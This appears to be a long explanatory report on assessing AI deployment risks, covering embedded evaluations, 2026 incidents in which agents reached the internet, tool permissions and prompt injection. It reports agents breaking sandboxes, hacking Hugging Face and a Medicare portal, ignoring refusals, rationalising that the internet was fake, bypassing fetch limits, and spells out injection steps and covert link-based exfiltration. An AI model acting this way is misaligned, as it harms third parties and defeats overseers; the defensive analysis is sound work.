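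The first embedded assessment took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. According to the podcast host Wiblin, the tester was asked to imagine being an evil Claude and work out how to launch a "rogue AI deployment" without getting caught. The tester found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That is a lot for one person in three weeks, and it is probably the best argument for embedded assessments.

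The exercise contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of the risks from companies' internal use of AI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic took part, and none had the right to approve the published report. METR wants regular outside assessments of this kind throughout the industry.

The next embedded assessment was an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, by METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research. The team had six days at OpenAI. It couldn't query the model involved, and there was so much material that it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, who found these agents' output often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

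### Have the companies kept their September pledges?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic has since done most of what it committed to, while OpenAI has started to provide access on much narrower terms.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report from October, says the researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. It gave up the right to block METR's publications, though it can ask for redactions in narrow categories such as customer data and model architecture. METR can explain publicly what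 kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the request.

Six people can't examine everything, however. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He predicts that METR's staff will use most of their capacity just to keep up with the documents.

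Anthropic's other choice of evaluator is harder to defend. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

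It is too early to judge what Anthropic's arrangement with METR will produce. METR has since published a major study of the company, but Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this work began earlier and is separate from the pledge. The study does show how much redactions can matter. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, and argued that publishing the details would have helped other companies speed up. He may be right, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR for much of the assessment.

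OpenAI announced its pilot on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four research groups that study how AI models behave or work internally.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their controls, including during internal use | OpenAI selects the staff it can talk to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
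| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The terms are better than nothing, and some are fairly good. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. OpenAI can withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because sharing it isn't technically feasible. But it agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, which the two organisations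 intend to follow with a longer one in early 2027.

The assessors still have less access than OpenAI's employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

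The limits on conversation matter because employees often know where the problems are. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Employees may also be reluctant to talk. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. All three regard the pilot as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already publicly promised.

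thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI's rule that a model must pass a safety review before internal use is one of those practices, so outsiders still have to take the company's word that the reviews take place.

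## Giving a model access to the internet

An engineer may need only minutes to connect a model to the internet, but few other changes add so many affordances at once. The number added depends on the kind of connection.

### Five grades of access

In the most limited grade of internet access, the developer saves a large collection of web pages and lets the model search and browse them offline. The model can find information that its training data lacked, but nothing newer than the saved pages. Some pages may be hostile, but the developer can scan them first, and an attacker can't change them in response to what the model does. If the isolation works, nothing the model does reaches anyone outside.

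Live search gives a model current information, but it can also leak small amounts of private data, because every query goes to the company that runs the search engine. If a model working on a confidential merger searches for the two firms' names together, it gives the search company a strong hint about the merger.

A model that can read any page is exposed to whatever strangers put online, including prompt injection. Its requests also go to servers that strangers control, so an attacker who tricks the model into revealing information can collect it directly.

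Once a model can send data or fill in forms, it can act on other people's systems as any visitor can, for example by posting comments, making bookings or reporting a crime. With unrestricted connections, it can do much more than a browser allows, such as installing software and contacting or attacking any machine that accepts a connection.

These grades are a good starting point for an assessment, but how much they differ depends on the model. A weak model can do much more if it can fill in forms than if it can only read pages. A model that is good at finding security flaws may be able to turn read-only access into something close to an unrestricted connection.

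### Why reading and writing are hard to separate

A browser gets a page by sending a request, which contains an address that can include almost any text. Search engines commonly put the user's search terms there. A model could put a customer's name or a password in the address instead, and the site's owner would find it in the server's log. Some websites also take an action when someone opens a link, such as confirming a subscription.

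A developer can narrow this channel by letting the model follow only links that already exist, but even this "read-only" access can leak data, because choosing one of k links can convey up to log₂ k bits. On a page with 1,000 links, each click can convey about 10 bits, so 13 such clicks are enough to leak a 128-bit encryption key. This works only if someone who can see the visits knows how the clicks encode the data, so it is unlikely to happen by accident.

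In the 2021 paper *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI described a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using the live web, both in training and afterwards. It could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links. They worried that a model that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and that training would reinforce this behavior if it worked. They considered the risk from WebGPT very low because it couldn't fill in forms and was far too weak to widen its own access. They added that the burden of proving a model safe should grow with its capabilities, even for something as ordinary as web access.

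By 2026, some models were strong enough to widen their own access.

### The access people assumed in 2026

In four incidents that year, the models' actual access was broader than the people running them had assumed.

| Incident | Access assumed | Access the models had |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July | No internet, only an internal service that supplied software packages | The open internet, through flaws in that service |
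| Anthropic's security evaluations, disclosed in July | No internet | An open connection to the internet |
| The Australian Medicare portal, June | The web, for looking up answers | The web, plus the ability to run instructions on a government server |
| AISI's security evaluation, July | The live internet, for downloading tools | The same connection, with no limit on whom they contacted |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents first got online on 26 May, during training. An OpenAI team noticed disallowed internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a July outage of the package service didn't know how significant the earlier activity was. The company rebuilt the service by 8 July, and agents were online again the same day.

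The agents then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to a security test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other public services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code at Hugging Face and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

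OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its frontier reinforcement learning runs. It also began isolating risky workloads more strictly, so that a single compromised service wouldn't be enough to get a model online.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm whose test environment Anthropic was using, had left them connected to the internet.

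The most serious harm occurred in a test where an invented company happened to have the same name as a real website. In four runs, the model attacked the real company, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Anthropic had managed to contact two organisations by then, and neither had noticed anything.

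Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs of trouble. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also reassigned some teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous roles. A much larger search then found a fourth incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet*, all four incidents came from tests built by the same partner.

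In the Medicare incident, OpenAI asked an internal agent that lacked the usual public safeguards to research medical spending. When the statistics portal blocked its access to some data, the agent broke into the government server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent read internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server.

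OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact as relatively minor and the agent's use of three other Australian websites as "entirely normal". The later timeline, however, includes a failed attempt to get non-public data from one of the three.

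The Australian government set up a taskforce and opened a forensic investigation. The responsible minister also asked for the portal's data to go to a newer, better-protected platform.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a security challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access, with the providers' cyber filters off. In 10 runs, the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

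Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) included at least one such action. This is a poor estimate of how often the model would behave this way, because one agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is adding finer network controls and live monitoring of tests. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed similar cases on the same day.

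### Failures of configuration and failures of behaviour

One way to separate the causes is to change one thing at a time, asking first whether the harm would still have happened with the same model and only the access people intended, and then whether it would have happened with a better-behaved model and the access this one actually had.

Correct isolation would have prevented the Anthropic incidents, so they were configuration failures. At first, Anthropic considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This view has some merit, because the models' task was to attack a system and they had false information about where they were.

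But the models also behaved badly. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real but didn't stop. Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. An internal research model stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

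Anthropic later put more of the blame on Claude's behaviour. The company attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems, in a statement quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. It has since identified those problems as biased reasoning, where Claude dismissed evidence that it was on the real internet, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. This account seems fairer than the first. Anthropic had also cautiously suggested that newer models might respond better, since the one that stopped was the newest, but three uncontrolled cases are very little evidence for that.

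The package service was a weak point in OpenAI's configuration, but a better-behaved model wouldn't have exploited it. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but carried on. Others saw what was happening and refused to join in.

A model's configuration and the tasks it is given also affect its behaviour. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during the same security evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software, which the original evaluation had left out. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), and those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. AISI found that a faulty prompt in some of its runs had led the agent to believe that the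 task had no legitimate solution. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because the agent also broke the rules in some runs where it had what it needed.

In the AISI case, the connection worked as intended, so the failure is hard to classify as a configuration error. The problem was that AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and didn't reconsider it quickly enough as the models improved. A developer therefore has to reassess a model's access when the model changes, even if the access stays the same.

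The main failure in the Medicare case was the agent's behaviour. It had a legitimate reason to visit the portal but ignored a refusal. A flaw in a server that OpenAI didn't own also contributed. A developer can decide which websites a model may visit, but what the model can do there depends on how well other people have secured them.

### Access during training and evaluation

All four incidents happened in training or testing, so a review before public release would have come too late to prevent them. The models also lacked some of the usual protections, so a model's most dangerous configuration may be one that customers never use.

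Internet access is also dangerous during training, because training can reward what the model does with it. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack. As the run went on, agents searched more often for hidden files and evaluation code, and probed the limits of their tools, and training then reinforced this behaviour. WebGPT's developers had worried about the same mechanism with Wikipedia.

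It isn't clear whether the Medicare breach happened in training or evaluation. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* calls it a training exercise, but also relays OpenAI's description of an evaluation. The website's owner suffers the same intrusion either way, so a developer's rules should be equally strict for both.

Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations in October. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company had found more incidents, including some on US government websites, though it considered them much less severe than the earlier ones. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a real online form after being told to stop before submitting it. In another, a model sent police a tip containing invented information, which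 the system flagged as spam. Southern (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the findings covered internal use as well as tests.

Anthropic also built tools to detect and block such actions, and they blocked all of the reported cases. But the company already knew about these cases, as with OpenAI's replays of its long-running model.

Two weeks later, OpenAI went further and paused frontier training. It had already replaced live internet access in that training with what it calls an "offline world", a stored copy of the web in which models can practise browsing and using applications, but on 20 September a model got out through the DNS error described earlier. OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break the isolation, and restarted training on 1 October.

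According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI had kept a few connections for jobs such as logging and authentication, and almost every one of these services had flaws that gave those agents limited internet access. The company fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says the agents found no route online that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to use or easy to spot. OpenAI plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that it hasn't said what those improvements would be.

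The practical objection is the burden on research. InfoCom cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who said in September that training needs many different resources and that thousands of researchers build and modify the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect require moving the research teams into them. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. His argument is strong against disconnecting whole buildings but weaker against OpenAI's policy, which keeps the models off the open internet and lets staff connect as before.

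A better objection is that tests without internet access don't show how a model behaves with it. A saved page can't reject a request the way the Medicare portal did unless somebody has built the rejection into the copy. AISI allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. A developer that never tests a model online will first see how it behaves there when the product launches.

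Training models only on imitation websites may also carry a risk. Claude attacked real systems partly because its prompt led it to believe that everything around it was simulated. A model trained entirely offline might similarly assume that real websites are simulated. This is speculation, but a developer could check for it.

The objection is a good reason to do some live testing after the tests on imitation targets are finished. Testers can start by giving the model live internet access only to websites that they own or whose owners have agreed to take part. They can then let it read a limited set of public sites under close supervision. These tests won't reproduce everything a model might encounter on the open web, so the first months of public browsing still need monitoring. Testing on strangers' computers should require a much stronger justification than realism.

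### What an assessment should check

The assessor should first find out which destinations the model can reach, directly or through other systems, by following every connection outwards until it ends. A list of approved websites isn't enough. In OpenAI's July evaluation, the sandbox could reach the package service and the package service could reach the internet, so a single flaw could give the model internet access.

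Each remaining connection adds risk, even if it looks safe. Suppose a sandbox connects to ten services, each with an independent 5% chance of having a flaw that would let the model escape. The chance that at least one has such a flaw is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. OpenAI's agents found flaws in almost every service they examined, so 5% may be far too low for a strong model.

The developer should then check whether the isolation holds when someone tries to break it. In Anthropic's evaluations, the connection was open, so a test as simple as loading a web page from inside the environment might have exposed the problem. Finding the flaws in OpenAI's package service required skilled attackers, and testing for such flaws now means using models at least as capable as the one the sandbox has to contain. Since researchers keep changing the environments, the developer should repeat both kinds of test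 after each change to the network.

Customers accept some risk by signing up for a product, but the assessor also has to consider people who had no such choice, such as the software maintainer in the AISI case and the owners of the 15 systems in Anthropic's case. They may not notice an intrusion, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that nothing went wrong. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why the government's systems had missed the breach.

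The developer should decide before the test who will warn outsiders, and how quickly. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August but didn't tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message the next day, and the prime minister's office found out nine days after the email. Anthropic was faster once it knew about its incidents. It notified the affected organisations within about four days, though it was still trying to reach one of them when it published its account.

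Finally, someone has to be able to cut the connection and know that they are allowed to. AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of its alert, but the agents had been taking unsanctioned actions since 25 July, three days before the alert. At OpenAI, people saw a warning sign in late May, but the agents kept their access into July. The company has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The person on duty should be able to disconnect a model as soon as it appears somewhere it shouldn't be, without first working out how it got there.

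## Giving a model tools and permissions

Besides browsers, developers give models tools that search a mailbox, run code, edit customer records or pay invoices. People who read a chatbot's answer have a chance to notice a mistake before acting on it, but when a model uses tools, its mistake can take effect before anyone has seen it.

### How a model calls a tool

A model uses a tool by writing a request that the harness (the software around the model) carries out. The developer first gives the model a description of each tool and of the inputs it requires. The model writes its request in a fixed format, giving, for example, the name of a calendar tool and a date. The harness checks the request against any rules the developer has set and runs the tool. It then adds the result, usually as text, to the model's input, and the model either answers the user or writes another request.

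"This assistant can send email" can mean that the model can write a valid request, that the harness includes an email tool, or that the tool has a login for a particular account. These are separate facts, and an assessor needs to check all three. For example, removing a tool doesn't always remove the access. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) points out that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, but also through a browser with the user's login details or a code tool with the right access tokens.

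Authority is the easiest of the three to overlook, because tools often inherit it from the machine they run on. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) calls this "ambient authority". It can give an agent or its users more access than they should have, even when the software has no flaws. A coding agent that only needs to review some files may be running on a server that also holds the keys to the company's cloud storage. An agent in a well-isolated container may be able to start an automated build process that has far more access than the agent does. And if a company's assistant uses its own broad account, employees can ask it for documents they aren't allowed to open.

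An agent can do something nobody authorised even when its tools are correctly limited. *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI's guide for corporate customers, gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, so the payment tool would allow the payment, but the company never authorised the agent to sign contracts. OpenAI's principle is that connecting a tool doesn't give an agent permission to do everything the tool can do. This is harder to enforce than a spending limit, because someone has to decide whether renewing a subscription is part of processing invoices.

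Models also sometimes use access that nobody gave them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks could only be solved by escaping. In that test, Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5.

### Reading, computing and changing things

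Stein sorts tools into *perception* tools, which read data (such as a search engine), *reasoning* tools, which analyse it (such as a calculator), and *action* tools, which change something outside the model (such as a tool for sending email).

For action tools, an assessor should also ask whether the tool's effects can be undone. An edit to a file is easy to reverse if the company keeps old versions, but an email can't be unsent. Reading can also have permanent effects if the agent leaks what it has read.

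The kind of interface a model uses is a poor guide to the danger. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single mouse click can confirm a destructive operation. A typed command usually carries more authority than a click, but it is often easier to audit.

OpenAI suggests working out an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing it can do before it needs another independent decision. If an agent drafts emails for a person to approve, the maximum effect through that tool is a bad draft, but if it can also send them, it's the worst message the agent could send to anyone. Even when a person approves each email, the agent has already read information while drafting it, so the assessor has to consider what the agent read and whether that information could get out some other way.

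### What 177,000 tools do

Stein, a researcher at AISI and the University of Oxford, studied the tools developers were making for agents. The data come from servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Each server is a small program that offers one or more tools. Stein searched the code-hosting site GitHub and a registry called Smithery. After removing duplicates and entries that weren't servers, Stein found 177,436 tools on 19,388 servers, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

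Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the tools as perception, reasoning or action. Fourteen people with machine learning degrees each checked 100 of them and agreed with the model's classification 81% of the time.

Over the 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. General-purpose tools, which work in open-ended settings such as the web or a whole computer, rose from 41% to 50%, and nearly all of those downloads were of action tools. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and about 90% of the downloads. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work, such as administering computer systems, but the number of servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

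These figures measure use only roughly. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download data, and people may install a server that no agent ever calls. The study also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a popular server with many rarely used action tools would inflate the share of action tools. The data leave out private tools and most connectors built into chatbots. The direction of the shift is therefore more certain than its size. The shift also appears among tools published by registered companies, where action tools went from 21% to 71% of downloads.

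As general-purpose tools become more common, it gets harder to judge an agent's risk from its list of tools. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious risk, and a developer can leave it out. A browser logged in to the right account can also transfer cryptocurrency, and it can do thousands of other things. An assessor learns more from the accounts the browser is logged in to and the sites it can reach than from seeing "browser" on the list.

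### Why tools need testing together

Tools that are safe separately can be dangerous together. OpenAI gives the example of a tool that reads sensitive data and another that sends messages to outsiders, which together create a way to leak the data. It recommends testing combinations as well as individual tools. But 20 tools make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so a developer has to choose which combinations to test.

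Goel ran a small experiment with an agent built on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The agent had five tools, for reading files, writing files, running commands, making web requests and starting an automated pipeline. Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times before adding any protections. The agent went beyond its task in 40% of runs when it had access to a more powerful tool than it needed, and in 90% when a file contained planted instructions. It did so in every run of the other two scenarios, one with secrets available in its environment and one with a pipeline script that sent secrets out.

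The results show that tools can combine to leak secrets even when each one works properly, so checking each tool for faults would have missed the problem. We can't infer from them how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, because Goel designed the scenarios to bring out these risks. Even in those scenarios, four unsafe runs out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

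### Prompt injection and the rules on combinations

The combinations that have received the most attention are those that make prompt injection dangerous. A typical attack works like this:

1. The attacker puts instructions somewhere an agent is likely to read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document.
2. A user asks the agent for something ordinary, such as a summary of new messages.
3. The harness fetches the attacker's text and adds it to what the model is reading.
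4. The model treats the planted instructions as part of its task and writes a tool request.
5. The harness runs the request with the user's credentials, because it looks like any other request from the model.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains why step 4 happens. The user's request and the attacker's text reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and models can't reliably tell which instructions to trust based on where they came from. Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking, where the attacker is the user rather than, as is usual in prompt injection, someone targeting the user.

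The "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. According to Willison, an attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into sending out the private data. Removing any one of them prevents this attack, because the agent then has no private data to send, never reads the attacker's instructions, or has no way to send the data out.

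Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a single session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the developer should use some other reliable check. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, which is an improvement because an attacker could tell an agent to delete the user's files rather than steal them.

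#### Email and web requests

Suppose a company has an assistant that can read a user's email but can't send any. The mailbox contains private data and untrusted content, since anyone can write to the user. An instruction planted in an email could spoil a summary, but the assistant can't send the data to the attacker. The company's second assistant can request any web page but can't access the user's accounts. It may read hostile pages, and it can send data out in the addresses it requests, but it has little to reveal beyond what the user typed. The company tests both assistants, finds the risks acceptable, and decides to combine them.

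| Assistant | Private data | Untrusted content | A way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads email | Yes | Yes | No |
| Requests web pages | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An attacker can now email the user and, in the message, tell the assistant to find something private and include it in the address of a web request. Neither tool has changed, so the company could repeat both original tests and get the same reassuring results.

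The company could fix this by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, allowing web requests only to addresses from a trusted source, or asking the user to approve each request. The first option would make the assistant much less useful, and it would fail if an attacker took over a trusted sender's account. The second seems better for an assistant that mainly needs to look up a few known sites.

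The "No" for the email assistant also needs checking. Willison notes that a tool can leak data by loading an image or offering the user a link to click. If the app displays images in its summaries, the assistant may already be able to send data out.

Using separate sessions for email and browsing would also work, provided that nothing carries over between them. With persistent memory, the assistant might save a planted instruction while browsing on Monday and follow it on Tuesday when it has access to the mailbox.

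### Harms the rule misses

Meta's examples include a coding agent that can use and change some of a company's production systems. The agent satisfies the rule because the developer filters out untrusted data, but it could still misunderstand a request and delete a live database. Stein cites real cases in which agents' mistakes deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. Backups and narrower credentials would do more to limit these harms than filtering out untrusted data.

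The rule also protects outsiders less than it protects the agent's user. An agent with web access but no private data satisfies the rule, though an attacker could still use the agent to send spam. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without instructions from an attacker.

A model may also get around the restriction meant to remove one of the three properties. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. In other cases, it worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. Still, one of Meta's example agents depends on limits on which web addresses it can request, so a developer who uses that safeguard should test whether the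 model tries to get around it.

An assessor can use the rule to find one serious kind of danger quickly, without estimating how often attacks succeed. But the assessor should also consider what would happen if the agent used each action tool at the wrong time or on the wrong thing.

### How often injection succeeds

Injection was a problem for products well before the 2026 models. Willison's list of systems where people had demonstrated data theft of this kind runs from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, in February 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of these, usually by blocking the route the data took rather than by making the model immune to injection.

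Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed measurements. The table gives results for four of its models, as reported by The Decoder and VentureBeat. Gray Swan is a security firm that tests AI systems.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | Same | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Same | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
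| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general injection test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Same | 15 | 2.0% |

Attackers succeed much more often when they can make many attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a success rate of 4.7% for a single attempt and 63% for 100 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been over 99% (1 − 0.953^100). Some situations are probably much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts soon succeed in the easy ones and keep failing in the hard ones. A developer can therefore infer little about its own product from an average rate, because the product could be one of the easy cases.

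The setting matters just as much. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Opus 4.6 worked in the restricted coding environment, but most eventually worked when the same model used a graphical interface with extended thinking turned on. Testing only the coding agent would not have revealed the weakness in the graphical interface.

Newer models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the model's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. But this doesn't show that the problem is solved. By the 3/n rule used earlier, zero successes in 129 scenarios are compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, even if the scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers will try. They probably aren't, since attackers can look for whatever the tests left out. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025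 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

A developer also can't assume that the next model will be better in every respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it includes. But the card also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions, and that it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than the other models Anthropic compared. These tests of agents left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, so the results reflect the model's own behavior more closely than the behavior customers see.

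Other companies' results are hard to compare with these. In a spring 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published prompt injection results for Opus 4.8 on tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, and showed how they changed with repeated attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks on connectors (links to outside services), and Google had published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models. Resisting known attacks is easier than resisting an attacker who adapts. Anthropic tested its Chrome extension in 2025 with an automated attacker that tried and combined many techniques already known to work.

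To inform a decision about a new tool, a prompt injection success rate should be reported with the setting, the number of attempts, the safeguards, and whether the attacker could adapt. Willison objects to products that claim to stop 95% of attacks because that would be a failing grade in web security, where attackers can keep trying. He's right about agents that can make payments or read medical records, but 95% may be fine for an agent that can only rearrange a playlist.

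### Who is responsible for someone else's tool

OpenAI's guide says that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome. If OpenAI or another provider runs the platform, that provider is responsible for securing it and protecting any credentials it stores. The customer decides which data the agent can use and what it may do. This allocation suits OpenAI, which sells agents, but it is reasonable for a large company with a security team, because the company knows which of its records are sensitive and OpenAI may not.

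It is much less reasonable for an individual who adds a calendar tool from one developer and a browser tool from another. Willison warns that MCP encourages people to mix tools in this way, and that vendors can't protect them when they do. The calendar tool's developer doesn't know about the browser tool. The user knows about both but may never have heard of prompt injection. The company that trained the model may not know about either, particularly if the harness runs on the user's own computer.

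The harness developer is usually best placed to catch a dangerous combination, because its software connects all the tools. Meta suggests that tools could declare which of its three properties they have. The harness could then warn the user, or block the connection, when a new tool would give the agent all three.

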